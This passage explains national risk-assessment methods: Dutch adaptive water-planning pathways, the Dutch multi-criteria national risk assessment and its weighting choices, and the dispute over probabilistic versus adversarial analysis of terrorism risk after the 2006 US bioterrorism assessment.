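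They tried it on a simplified version of a real planning problem at the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. In the scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the Dutch population either fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million. A successful plan would prevent floods for a century, keep water shortages to about one year in ten, and avoid harming nature.

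Every action has a tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the objectives. The date when that happens, called its sell-by date, depends on the scenario. By the paper's estimate, the existing policy would last about 30 years, and managing the lake more flexibly would add about ten. Raising the lake's level by 10 centimetres with the existing infrastructure would be enough until the 2050s. Raising it by 1.1 metres would be enough beyond 2100 but would cost far more and damage shallow-water habitats.

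The paper shows these actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Each line ends at the action's tipping point, and planners can switch to another line before then. People with different politics prefer different routes. Someone who trusts the state to control nature might raise the lake, while someone who puts the environment first might ask farmers to grow crops that need less water. But both could accept using water more efficiently at first, so the government could start with that before settling the disagreement.

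It would still have to keep the later routes open. A large rise in the lake would not be needed before about 2080, but new houses on low ground near the shore could make it impossible. The authors therefore suggested restricting construction there and funding research on crops that tolerate salt or drought.

Planners watch signposts to know when to change lines. In this case the signposts included sea level, farmland and crops, and public attitudes to flooding and drought. Each needs a trigger, the value at which planners act. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point because a dike or a sluice takes years to build.

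The Dutch government's Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences and water supply, adopted the approach, according to the University of Twente doctoral thesis *Anticipating change* (2013). The dates were rough because Haasnoot and colleagues had no fast model of the lower Rhine delta and relied on expert judgement and older model results. Newer results suggested that the existing policy might last about 50 years rather than 30. A planner can tolerate that error if the first steps are cheap and the signposts work.

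Signposts do not always work. Planners can easily track sea level and land use, which change gradually, but extreme floods and droughts vary so much from year to year that they might not notice a real trend until it was too late to build anything. The method also works only if the danger develops more slowly than the response to it. An outbreak can become a pandemic within weeks, while a vaccine factory takes years to build, so planners cannot wait for an outbreak before starting construction. Pathways therefore suit chronic risks better than most acute ones. For an acute risk, planners can use signposts to decide when to release a stockpile or expand a hospital, but they must already have the stockpile and the staff.

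### When there is no good model

Water is well suited to simulation because engineers know the equations for how it moves through rivers and reservoirs. Nobody has comparable equations for how policing, poverty and the internet affect recruitment to a terrorist group. A new technology may also change the relationships that a model assumes. If those relationships are wrong, every run of the model will contain the same error, even if it is run with thousands of different inputs.

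The RAND study had this problem too. Wonderland did not include education or scientific research, so the team could not test policies on either. Most of the surprises the study's experts suggested required changing the model itself, not just the values of its variables.

Lempert and colleagues reply that their models need to produce a wide variety of plausible futures, not predictions, and that analysts can use several rival models if experts disagree. A model can even be a set of rules based on expert knowledge or a table for looking up results. By that standard the preparedness table is a model, although its figures came from judgement. The team would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out an important one. Popper adds that very detailed models are dangerous in their own way because fewer people can understand them and even their builders forget which assumptions they made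 for convenience.

This reply better justifies using models to criticise plans than to approve them. A crude model can show a plausible way for a plan to fail, and experts can then check whether it could happen. But if the search finds no failure, the plan may be sound, or the model may have left out whatever would defeat it. For terrorism, or for a technology that people barely understand, the second explanation is often just as likely.

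### The case for rough probabilities

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief that people should revise as evidence arrives. On this view, officials always have probabilities, even if vague or poor ones, and should use them. Even analysts who discard a future as implausible have judged its probability, by treating it as zero.

Bayesians can also object that maximin and minimax regret ignore useful information about probabilities. In the preparedness example, both rules lead to the same spending decision whether the chance of a deliberate release is 5% or one in a billion, and few ministers would want to spend money that way.

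The RAND team partly agreed. It described its method as consistent with Bayesian theory but opposite in order to Bayesian practice. Analysts usually begin by asking experts for the probability of every uncertainty, including dozens that depend on each other. The team wanted to improve the options first and ask for probabilities at the end, when only one or two uncertainties still affected the choice. It also thought people judge likelihoods and values more comfortably when comparing actual policies.

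The preparedness example shows how much this can help. If we keep the chance of no emergency at 80% and ignore deliberate release for simplicity, the other 20 percentage points are divided between influenza and a new virus. The factory has the lowest expected loss if influenza gets less than 6 points, the hospital reserve if it gets between 6 and about 11, and the stockpile if it gets more. Experts who gave influenza 12 and 18 points could stop arguing, because both figures favour the stockpile. The two panels' disagreement matters because they gave influenza 15 and 3 points, which favour the stockpile and the factory respectively. Further evidence would have to settle which of the three ranges influenza's probability falls in.

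Without such evidence, a Bayesian might trust both panels equally and average their figures. The hospital reserve then has the lowest expected loss, at about £25.2 billion, compared with £25.7 billion for the stockpile and £27.1 billion for the factory. Minimax regret led to the same choice. The difference in expected loss is small, however, and a Bayesian who gave the first panel 60% of the weight would buy the stockpile.

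Averaging expert estimates is harder to defend when they are very far apart. If one panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%, the average is about 5%, and it would hardly change if the first panel cut its estimate to one in a million. The average then mostly reflects the second panel's estimate and how much weight it gets. A minister would learn more from knowing how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the more expensive option to be worth buying.

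## The Dutch multi-criteria risk assessment, from 2007

The preparedness table gave every loss in pounds, which made the options easy to compare. But disasters do many kinds of harm. A flood can ruin farmland, a pandemic can close schools, and a terrorist attack can frighten people who were nowhere near it. Since 2007 the Dutch government has used multi-criteria analysis to compare such harms without converting them all into money. Officials use the results to decide which response capabilities to strengthen.

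The official guide to the method is *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, by Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues (2012). They came from a consultancy, research institutes, the intelligence service and the security ministry.

### From a theme to a cabinet decision

The guide describes a yearly cycle in which a steering group of senior ministry officials chooses the themes. Members of the steering group, regional authorities and the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts can all propose themes. The network, a group of research institutes and government agencies, has carried out the assessments since the early 2010s.

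The analysts then write scenarios with outside experts. Each scenario must be detailed enough for others to work out which response capabilities would help. British assessors must use the worst plausible version of a risk, but the Dutch can choose a severe version, a probable one or something in between. They write several versions if each would call for different capabilities.

After experts have scored the scenarios, a working group led by the responsible ministry looks for weak points in the country's defences. A small group of officials compares the proposals from all the working groups, and the cabinet decides which to adopt. Each year, the cabinet sends parliament a letter reporting its decisions and progress on earlier ones.

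This arrangement separates the people who score a risk from those who decide what to spend on it, though not completely. The ministries choose the themes, set the limits of each scenario and approve the results, so they could keep an awkward subject off the list. But the yearly cycle makes omissions easier to correct than they were with the fifteen American planning scenarios. The risk diagram in the 2012 guide shows 45 scenarios, including two influenza pandemics and several kinds of extremism.

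### Five interests and ten criteria

Dutch officials treat a crisis as a matter of national security if it could seriously damage one of five "vital interests". They measure the damage using ten criteria.

| Vital interest | Impact criteria |
|---|---|
| Territorial security | Loss of territory or its use; damage to the country's international position |
| Physical safety | Deaths; serious injury and chronic illness; lack of basic necessities |
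| Economic security | Costs and damage to the economy |
| Ecological security | Long-term damage to nature and the environment |
| Social and political stability | Disruption of daily life; damage to the democratic system; fear, anger and unrest |

Experts give the scenario a class on each criterion, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), or an X if the criterion does not apply. Fewer than 10 deaths is an A, 10 to 100 is a B, and so on up to an E for more than 10,000. The cost thresholds also rise tenfold at each step, from an A below €50 million to an E above €50 billion.

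Political and psychological harm is harder to count. Experts assess damage to democracy by judging how many of six indicators, such as the independence of the courts, the scenario affects, how badly and for how long. They assess fear and anger using nine factors that tend to upset people, including an unknown cause, a feeling that the authorities are to blame, and human malice. An attack therefore tends to score higher on this criterion than an accident that kills the same number of people. Having a separate criterion for public feeling at least shows how much it adds, though some risk analysts would prefer to leave it out.

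The experts count only direct effects and those that follow almost automatically. If a chemical plant explodes and the authorities evacuate a town, the harm from the evacuation counts only if the scenario includes the evacuation. This matters a great deal for a pandemic, where much of the disruption may come from closures the government orders. Two teams could agree about the virus and still give very different scores because only one included school closures in its scenario.

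For each criterion, the experts record an expected class, a lower limit and an upper limit. The limits can reflect poor data or disagreement. If most experts expect C and a minority argues for E, the upper limit can be E.

### The chance of a story

The Dutch judge a scenario's likelihood over a five-year period. This is usually the next five years, but analysts can choose a later period, such as 15 to 20 years from now, when a trend is slow or the necessary defences would take a long time to build. For accidents and natural disasters the classes are:

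| Class | Chance in five years |
|---|---|
| A, highly unlikely | below 0.05% |
| B, unlikely | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| C, somewhat likely | 0.5% to 5% |
| D, likely | 5% to 50% |
| E, highly likely | above 50% |

The middle classes each span a factor of ten, compared with a factor of five in Britain. Van der Horst and colleagues argue that such wide classes are justified because reliable statistics exist for only a few of the scenarios.

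Experts estimate the chance of a cluster of similar scenarios with comparably serious consequences, rather than the chance of the exact story, because every added detail makes a story less likely. If a certain kind of disaster has an 8% chance (a D), adding five independent details, each with an even chance of being right, would reduce the chance of the whole story to 0.25% (a B). A detailed scenario would then look safer than a vague one. In the guide's example, experts estimate the chance that a certain type of terrorist group murders a well-known Dutch person, not that a particular group murders a particular person in a particular place.

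Adding detail to a scenario lowers its likelihood. Assessing a cluster of similar events avoids this problem, but experts still have to decide which events are similar enough to include. A broad cluster has a higher likelihood than a narrow one, and nobody can check the choice against data.

To reach a score, the experts choose a class individually, then discuss their reasons and choose again. The most common answer becomes the expected class, and the highest and lowest become the limits, which the group can adjust if they seem too narrow. This method records disagreement well but does less to guard against a mistake that all the experts share. For malicious scenarios, the experts use verbal classes based on how conceivable the act is and how well protected the target is.

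Each scenario's scores determine its position on a risk matrix, called a risk diagram in the guide. Like the British, the Dutch keep likelihood and impact separate. Van der Horst and colleagues say one reason is that people do not always weigh the two equally.

### Adding up different harms

To add unlike harms together, multi-criteria analysis needs a value function and a weight for each criterion. The value function turns a result, such as 500 deaths, into a number. The weight determines how much that number counts in the total:

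V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the value on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

A weight compares the full range of one scale with the full range of another, so it sets a rate of exchange between them. Saying that deaths matter three times as much as money is therefore meaningless without specifying how many deaths and how much money. On the Dutch scales, the boundary between C and D is 1,000 deaths or €5 billion, and the boundary between D and E is 10,000 deaths or €50 billion. Giving both criteria the same weight implies a rate of €5 million per death. A minister who thinks that figure is too low should give deaths more weight.

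The weighted sum also assumes that a bad result on one criterion can be offset by good results on others, and that each harm counts the same whatever else is happening. The second assumption can fail in a severe crisis. For example, a shortage of drinking water is worse when the government has stopped functioning, because nobody can organise deliveries, but a weighted sum only adds the two harms.

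In the standard Dutch calculation, all ten criteria have equal weight. If cᵢ is the scenario's class on criterion i, the total impact is:

I = (1/10) × [v(c₁) + v(c₂) + … + v(c₁₀)]

The value function v gives an A 1 point, a B 3, a C 9, a D 27 and an E 81. A criterion that does not apply adds nothing. (Only the ratios matter, so analysts could multiply all the numbers by a constant.)

Deaths rise tenfold from one class to the next but points only triple, so a disaster that kills 5,000 people scores three times as much on deaths as one that kills 500. Across the scale, points grow roughly with the square root of the number of deaths. A value function that counted every death equally would multiply the points by ten with each class. Above 10,000 deaths the points stop growing, so a disaster that killed a million people would score the same on this criterion as one that killed 15,000. The scale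 was built for crises that disrupt the Netherlands, and it cannot distinguish those from far larger catastrophes.

The analysts know that these choices are debatable, and they routinely repeat the calculation with different ones:

- They use the lower and upper limits in place of the expected scores.
- They apply four alternative sets of weights.
- They give equal weight to the five interests, not to the ten criteria.
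- They replace the tripling with a linear scale (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) or with one that multiplies by ten.

Giving each criterion equal weight favors the interests that officials split into more criteria. Physical safety has three criteria and so gets 30% of the total weight, while the economy has one and gets 10%. Weighting the interests equally would give each 20% and double the influence of a purely economic crisis.

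The four alternative sets were originally meant to represent the different values Dutch people hold. The justice ministry's research centre investigated but could not confirm that they did. The analysts kept using them to find scenarios that would matter more to people with other priorities. That use is reasonable, but the government still has no evidence of how the public would weigh these harms.

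### A pandemic and a terrorist attack

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts' *National Risk Profile 2016* (2016) includes a scenario in which a severe influenza pandemic kills more than 14,000 people in the Netherlands, sends 40,000 to 50,000 to hospital and costs up to €5 billion. Among 30 scenarios, the pandemic has the second-highest total impact, after a severe flood from the sea, and a multiple terrorist attack ranks eighth.

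We can test how far this order depends on the weights by scoring both scenarios on the ten criteria of 2012. The analysts rated the pandemic's deaths, illness and disruption of daily life as catastrophic, and its cost estimate corresponds to class C. They judged that the territory and nature criteria did not apply. We assumed the pandemic's other classes, and all of the attack's, for illustration.

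| Criterion | Severe pandemic | Multiple attack |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | X (0) | B (3) |
| International position | B (3) | C (9) |
| Deaths | E (81) | C (9) |
| Injury and illness | E (81) | C (9) |
| Basic necessities | A (1) | X (0) |
| Economy | C (9) | C (9) |
| Nature | X (0) | X (0) |
| Daily life | E (81) | C (9) |
| Democratic system | A (1) | D (27) |
| Fear, anger and unrest | D (27) | E (81) |
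| **Average** | **28.4** | **15.6** |

With equal weights, the pandemic is clearly worse. The attack is rated worse on the two criteria that cover democracy and public fear, which together have 20% of the weight. If their share rises above about 39%, with the rest divided equally among the other eight criteria, the attack overtakes the pandemic. A reader who gives these two criteria twice their standard weight could therefore reasonably put the attack first.

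The official tests give a mixed answer:

| Calculation | Severe pandemic | Multiple attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for the ten criteria | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| Equal weights for the five interests | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| Linear points | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Points that multiply by ten | 3,111 | 1,151 |

The two scenarios tie on the linear scale because the attack does moderate harm of many kinds, and two Cs on that scale are worth more than an E. So the value function can matter as much as the weights.

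Changing one disputed score can shift the result more than most arguments about weights would. If the experts thought a severe pandemic would cause as much fear as an attack, they would raise its fear score from D to E. About 67% of the weight, rather than 39%, would then have to be on democracy and fear for the attack to overtake the pandemic.

The choice of scenario has an even larger effect in the published ranking. A mild influenza pandemic, with about 200 deaths, comes 26th, and an attack by a "violent loner" comes 29th. The multiple attack ranks far above the mild pandemic but below the severe one. Whether pandemics are worse than terrorism therefore depends on which pandemic and which attack are compared. The analysts put the chance of each pandemic at 10% in five years, based on the number of pandemics in the past century and the assumption that mild and severe ones were equally likely.

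### Scoring slow harms

The Dutch guide provides for "process scenarios", which describe gradual harms such as asbestos disease or a growing shortage of minerals, because a method built around sudden events can miss dangers that grow for decades. Analysts score these scenarios on the same criteria as floods and attacks and place them on the same diagram. Britain analyses its chronic risks separately.

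Van der Horst and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a rough sketch of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Doctors diagnosed the characteristic rash in about 6,500 people in 1994 and 22,000 in 2009. Analysts begin by describing the trend and what drives it, including how many ticks carry the infection, how well doctors can diagnose it, and what the government does. They then ask, for each of the ten criteria, which circumstances could lead to each class. For example, the loss of territory would be class A if the government closed woods with many ticks in one area for up to a month, and class C if it closed them nationwide for a whole summer.

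Next they combine these circumstances into at most three versions of the future, checking that each is consistent. In the mildest version of the Lyme scenario, annual cases rise by 2,000 each year until 2025, then level off as diagnosis improves and people at high risk receive a vaccine. In the worst, diagnosis does not improve, cases rise faster and faster, and the government reacts late by closing the woods, which angers the public and hurts tourism. The analysts thought the mildest version was the most likely. They can repeat the scoring for different periods, such as the next five years and the five years starting ten or twenty years from now.

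A process scenario includes government policy, since a harm that takes twenty years gives ministers time to respond or to make things worse. In this respect it resembles the adaptive pathways that Dutch water planners use, although it has no tipping points or signposts to show when to act.

The Lyme example also shows that very different scenarios can have about the same total. Even in the mildest version, more than 10,000 people become chronically ill, which scores an E. Nearly all the other criteria score an A or do not apply. The total is about 9, the same as for a scenario with a C on all ten criteria. The separate scores are more useful for deciding what to do, because a minister who saw only the total would not know whether the country faced a broad crisis or a single medical problem.

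### From a score to a proposal

According to the guide, the scores are preparation for the capability analysis. The working group for that analysis includes experts from ministries, local government, universities and business, who often did not write or score the scenario.

The working group starts by finding every D and E score and asking what caused it. For the severe pandemic in the 2016 profile, the main causes would be mass infection, pressure on intensive care and widespread absence from work. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts had already identified several weak points, including the supply of ventilators, space to isolate patients, and dependence on a few vaccine manufacturers. The group then makes a long list of prevention, preparation, response and recovery capabilities that might reduce the harm or make it less likely.

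It then cuts the list to about five, favouring capabilities that are far below the desired level and those that the country could improve quickly, cheaply or with lasting effect. Members can change the scenario's scores to reflect a proposed improvement and see how far the point would move on the diagram. For each proposal they state the expected effect, the rough cost, the time it would take, and whether the organisation responsible is willing to do it.

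Moving the point is a poor test by itself because the classes are so wide. If extra intensive care cut the pandemic's deaths from 14,000 to 10,100, the score for deaths would stay at 81 points, but saving another 200 lives would lower it to 27. The working group therefore has to look at the underlying numbers too.

The officials who compare the groups' proposals also see the long lists, because a capability that just misses one group's top five may be useful in many scenarios. This step is the closest in the cycle to Davis's capability-based planning. But Davis wanted planners to compare options within a fixed budget, while the Dutch officials give only a rough level of spending, such as thousands or millions of euros. They also consider political urgency and whether a ministry is likely to cooperate. These are sensible things to tell a cabinet, but they may lead the officials to pass over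 a valuable proposal that no ministry wants to take responsibility for.

### Vlek's objections

In 2013, the decision researcher Charles Vlek criticized the method in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* He objected that people with a stake in the outcome had little involvement, that the impact scoring was rigid, and that the assessors mixed different methods of judging likelihood. Marcel Mennen of the national public health institute and the others who wrote the guide had at least a partial answer to each point.

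Companies, regional authorities and emergency services can all take part, which could be a reply to the first objection. But they take part as experts and don't help decide what matters. Senior officials choose the themes, and the method's designers set the standard weights. Vlek's objection is stronger because the research centre failed to confirm the alternative weights, which were the closest the method came to representing the public's values.

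The paper gives a better defence of fixed scales, because scores would not be comparable if each group of experts could invent its own. Experts can also raise or lower many scores to allow for special circumstances, such as an unusually dense population. These adjustments do not remove the sharp steps between classes or the ceiling at 10,000 deaths, and they require another judgement from the experts.

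Vlek's objection to the likelihood scores is the hardest to answer. A D for a flood means a chance of 5% to 50%, while a D for an attack means that experts find it highly conceivable and see some signs of it. Both appear in the same column of the diagram, but nothing guarantees that they are equally likely. According to the guide, the country has little or no history of many of these events, so experts have to use whatever evidence exists. That justifies using several methods, but not reading the results as if they were on one scale.

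The guide also quotes the risk researcher Marjolein van Asselt, who described the assessment as a new way of thinking about uncertain futures, not a list of risks that anyone could estimate from statistics. In her view, the scores mainly help experts discuss what they do not know before the cabinet makes a broader judgement. This is the most convincing defence of the method, and it suggests that officials should pay more attention to the reasons behind the scores than to small differences in rank. Van der Horst and colleagues similarly advise readers to look at a scenario's class, not its exact position.

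### Changes in 2016, 2019 and 2022

The analysts published assessments annually up to 2014, then switched to broader, less frequent overviews. For the 2016 profile, they stopped relying on one detailed scenario for each type of risk. Instead, they first broke each risk down into "building blocks", the factors that determine how bad it could be. For infectious disease, these included the cause, the pathogen, how it spreads, how much time there is to respond, how many people it infects, and whether anyone is immune.

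Combining building blocks produces a range of scenarios, much as Davis produced many versions of one war by varying its inputs. But the Dutch published at most two scenarios for each type of risk, usually a standard one and a worst case, to show how widely the risk could vary. They did not run thousands of cases through a model. The building blocks for infectious disease included coronaviruses, but both human pandemics that the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts scored in the profile were influenza.

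The 2016 profile also had eleven criteria, because the analysts separated financial costs from lasting damage to the economy. If all criteria keep equal weight, this split raises the economy's share of the total weight from 10% to about 18%. The profile generally included a type of risk only if it did serious damage to at least one vital interest in at least one scenario, so that a low average could not hide a single severe harm.

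The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts' *National Risk Assessment* (2019) paid more attention to foreign threats. It added the international legal order as a sixth interest, and added digital infrastructure and the territory of allied states to the criteria for territorial security. Each new criterion reduces the influence of the existing ones unless analysts adjust the weights, so a country's totals from different years are not directly comparable. The assessment also noted that autonomous systems could disrupt essential services through design flaws or unexpected behaviour.

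The analysts did not reanalyse public health threats in 2019 because they judged the existing work up to date. They also left out questions about resilience and building up capabilities, which had been the purpose of the original cycle. A narrower assessment is easier to finish and harder for ministries to influence, but someone else then has to work out what a minister should buy in response to the risks.

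The network's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* has more than 60 scenarios in nine themes and also covers the Caribbean part of the kingdom. Experts scored most of the scenarios in online meetings in January and February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The scenarios already included the temporary occupation of a European Union member state, but the experts had not discussed the invasion itself.

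The 2022 method includes latent threats and wild cards alongside the scored scenarios and their building blocks. A latent threat is a danger that exists but has not yet become acute. In futures research, a wild card is a surprising event that seems very unlikely but would have enormous consequences. Describing these dangers without scoring them is more honest than inventing a class for them, but ministers can easily overlook them when they look at the diagram. In 2016, the analysts had similarly described some emerging risks only briefly because nobody could quantify their likelihood or consequences.

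The results of the 2022 assessment can be read by likelihood, by impact or by the two combined. Wildfires, attacks by lone terrorists and the side effects of cyberattacks stand out for likelihood, while a flood from the sea and a new pandemic like Covid-19 stand out for impact. Combining the two produces a list of nine threats, including a pandemic, an influenza epidemic, extreme heat, Russian hybrid operations and an attack on a cloud computing provider. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts leaves the choice between these readings to policymakers.

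## Assessing terrorism and extremism, 2006 to 2026

Vlek's complaint that a D for a flood and a D for an attack may mean different things applies to any government that rates terrorism and natural hazards on the same scale. American officials tried to deal with this by estimating numerical probabilities. In 2006 they ranked bioterrorism risks with a method that engineers use for reactor failures. This started a long argument about whether anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an intelligent opponent's choices.

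### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The usual formula for terrorism risk is:

Risk = T × V × C

T is the threat, the probability that someone attacks. V is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack would succeed. C is the consequence, the harm a successful attack does. If a building has a 10% chance of being attacked, half of such attacks would succeed, and a successful one would kill 40 people, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40, or two expected deaths.

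The same calculation works well for storms. Strengthening a roof reduces V without changing T, because roofs do not affect the weather. But an attacker can look for weak targets, so T depends on V. Suppose one site has a 10% chance of attack and 80% of attacks there would succeed, while the figures for a second site are 2% and 20%. An analyst who multiplied the average threat (6%) by the average vulnerability (50%) would get a 3% chance of a successful attack per site. The true average is 4.2%, because attackers are more likely to choose the weaker site.

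The formula causes more trouble when officials use it to decide what to protect. Suppose an attacker is going to strike one of two buildings. The attack has a 50% chance of success at either, and a successful attack would kill 100 people at A or 80 at B. Analysts think, based on past cases, that there is a 60% chance he will choose A. The government can spend its whole budget on one building, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%, or split it evenly, which cuts the chance to 30% at both. The table compares expected deaths if the 60% figure stays fixed with expected deaths if the attacker sees the protection and goes wherever he can expect to kill the most people.

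| Protection | Fixed odds | Attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 50 |
| All on A | 22 | 40 |
| All on B | 33.2 | 50 |
| Split evenly | 27.6 | 30 |

If the attacker responds to defenses, protecting only A saves ten lives, because he will move to his second choice, B, where expected deaths are 40. Assuming fixed odds overstates the saving at 24 lives and makes protecting A look like the best option. Splitting the budget is better. If protection improves in proportion to spending, the best plan puts about 58% of the money on A. An attack on either building would then cause about 27 expected deaths, so the attacker would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

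### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2004 President Bush ordered an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on biodefence. The Department of Homeland Security completed the first on 31 January 2006 and published the report that October, according to the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

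It used an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go in different directions. The tree began with how often a terrorist group would start an attack, continued through choices such as the agent and the target, and ended with the consequences. Dozens of experts estimated the probability of each branch. A computer then multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined them with casualty estimates from epidemic models.

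A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment at the department's request and reported in 2008. It credited the department with giving the problem a structure, but objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The committee said the probability that an opponent would choose a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should start with what terrorists want and can do, then work out which attack would suit them best.

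Five of the committee's members explained the objection for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes any attack look insignificant. Experts using this method before September 2001 would have assigned low probabilities to both the target and the use of aircraft, and the product would have been tiny.

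This argument is incomplete, because each path through a large tree should have a tiny probability, and a correct calculation adds up all the paths. The committee's more serious point was that the experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions did not depend on the consequences. Suppose one of 1,000 possible attacks would kill 10,000 people and each of the others would kill ten. If all are equally likely, the average is about 20 deaths, but an attacker who can identify the worst one and carry it out will kill 10,000.

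The committee also found errors unrelated to terrorists' psychology. The department had miscalculated the expected number of attacks, and had assumed that a second attack would be much like the first, although the first would change everyone's behaviour. It had asked experts for a range of possible values for each probability when only the average affected the results. Its epidemic models needed data that did not exist for any pathogen on the list. The department published only relative scores, without saying what they were relative to, so a minister could see that one agent scored twice as high as another but could not tell whether either justified spending a million dollars or a billion.

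The committee unanimously concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the Department of Homeland Security had corrected these faults. It also advised against extending the method to chemical and radiological attacks. The department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. By then it had updated the assessment for 2008, but Parnell and colleagues said none of the changes affected the committee's findings.

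### Making the attacker's choice a result

The committee proposed three kinds of model that calculate what an attacker would choose. The simplest keeps the tree but replaces the probabilities at the terrorists' decisions with a rule that they pick the branch with the greatest expected damage. Another uses game theory and allows the damage from each attack to vary randomly. The third is an optimisation model with three steps. The government chooses its defences, d. The attacker observes them and chooses an attack, a. The government then limits the damage with a response, m, using whatever it has already bought. If D is the expected damage before the response and M is the amount that the response prevents, the government is looking for:

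min over d, max over a, min over m, of [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)]

The right-hand column of the two-building table is a small example of this calculation, with the response left out. The formula also shows why the analysis of an attack should include response capabilities. A government can only use a response it has already paid for, and a response that works after many kinds of attack reduces the damage whichever of them the attacker picks.

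The model assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the government wants to avoid. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the review, gives a good reason to accept this assumption. If the attacker has other aims, the damage will be lower than the government planned for. The committee admitted that the model was very conservative and called that good management. However, like maximin, the model can lead the government to spend its whole budget defending against an attack that nobody is likely to attempt. The committee did not think any of its three models would necessarily be enough alone.

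It also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. The department already ran large exercises, but in the biggest, the defenders responded to attacks that the organisers had scripted. A red team can find a weakness that no expert thought of, but it cannot tell a minister how to divide money between that weakness and all the others.

### The argument over probabilities

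Ezell and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's approach, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and that a probability of attack, like a probability of an earthquake, describes what analysts currently know. Defenders of the approach also point out that intelligence agencies continually watch terrorist groups and can tell analysts about their aims and means, information that a model of a calculating attacker also needs.

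Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. (Brown had served on the committee.) They described an attacker who knows how officials rank five possible attacks. He avoids the top two because officials may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, who doesn't know what will work, picks whichever attack officials rate most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then prove correct, even one generated at random.

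Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because an attacker can also do his own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, everyone initially believes that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. A strong defence against one plan cuts that toll to 100,000, while lighter defences against both cut it to 200,000 for each. On these odds the attacker should choose B, so the government should defend against B. But he may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. Their figures imply the following expected deaths:

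| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B only | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, he attempts B if he learns from his research that it would work, and otherwise attempts A without knowing whether it will. In the third, he attempts only a plan that he knows will succeed, and chooses A if both would. If the government does not know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here is a light defence against both.

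They also claimed that better-informed attackers may pose less risk, because they will abandon plans that would fail. Their example does not support this. An attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds, so his overall chance of success is 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who can research neither and always attacks.

In another exchange that year, Brown and Cox said that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. That seems too strong. An analyst who knows only that the attacker can research plan B will correctly predict a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A, without knowing what the research will show. An official can also put odds on the rows of the table. If only the first and third rows are possible, defending against B alone is better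 only if the official is more than about 77% sure that the attacker can't find out anything useful. So the dispute is more about what to estimate than about whether to use probabilities. Experts can mislead a government if they guess the target directly and ignore how the attacker will choose it.

*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume common knowledge, so the defender does not have to treat each side as knowing the other's aims and beliefs. Analysts work out what the attacker would do under several assumptions about him, then weight those assumptions by plausibility.

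In the two-building example, officials might think there is a 70% chance that the attacker will respond to protection and a 30% chance that he will ignore it. Expected deaths are then about 35 if they protect only A and 29 if they split the budget. Protecting only A is better if the chance that he responds is below about 36%. Officials now have to guess how attackers choose targets. Past attacks provide some evidence about that, but it may be poor for a new group or a new kind of weapon.

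### How the Dutch and the British score intent

National assessments rarely model an attacker's decision in this way because they have to score dozens of risks in a few months. The Dutch guide, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, has a separate likelihood scale for "wilful" scenarios. The scale has five classes but no percentages.

| Class | What the experts judge |
|---|---|
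| A | No concrete indications, and the scenario is not conceivable |
| B | No concrete indications, but the scenario is possibly conceivable |
| C | No concrete indications, but the scenario is conceivable |
| D | The scenario is highly conceivable, and there are some indications of it |
| E | Concrete indications that the scenario will occur |

Experts then adjust the class for vulnerability. If the likely targets have little or no protection, a C becomes a D, and if they are well protected, it becomes a B. This is a rough verbal version of multiplying threat by vulnerability. On the Dutch scale for accidents, moving up one class means roughly a tenfold increase in likelihood. If the same held for attacks, an attack on poorly protected targets would be about a hundred times as likely to happen and succeed as one on well-protected targets. The guide gives no numbers for the verbal classes,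 so nobody can check whether that ratio is reasonable.

Scoring a cluster of similar scenarios gives the Dutch some protection against the problem of attackers who switch targets. If one station becomes safer and the attacker goes to another, the likelihood for the whole cluster need not change. The score is more vulnerable to gaps in intelligence. An organised group may leave traces that raise the class to D, while someone planning alone may leave none and stay at C however determined he is. A class E rating should soon become out of date, because police who had concrete indications of an attack would try to stop it.

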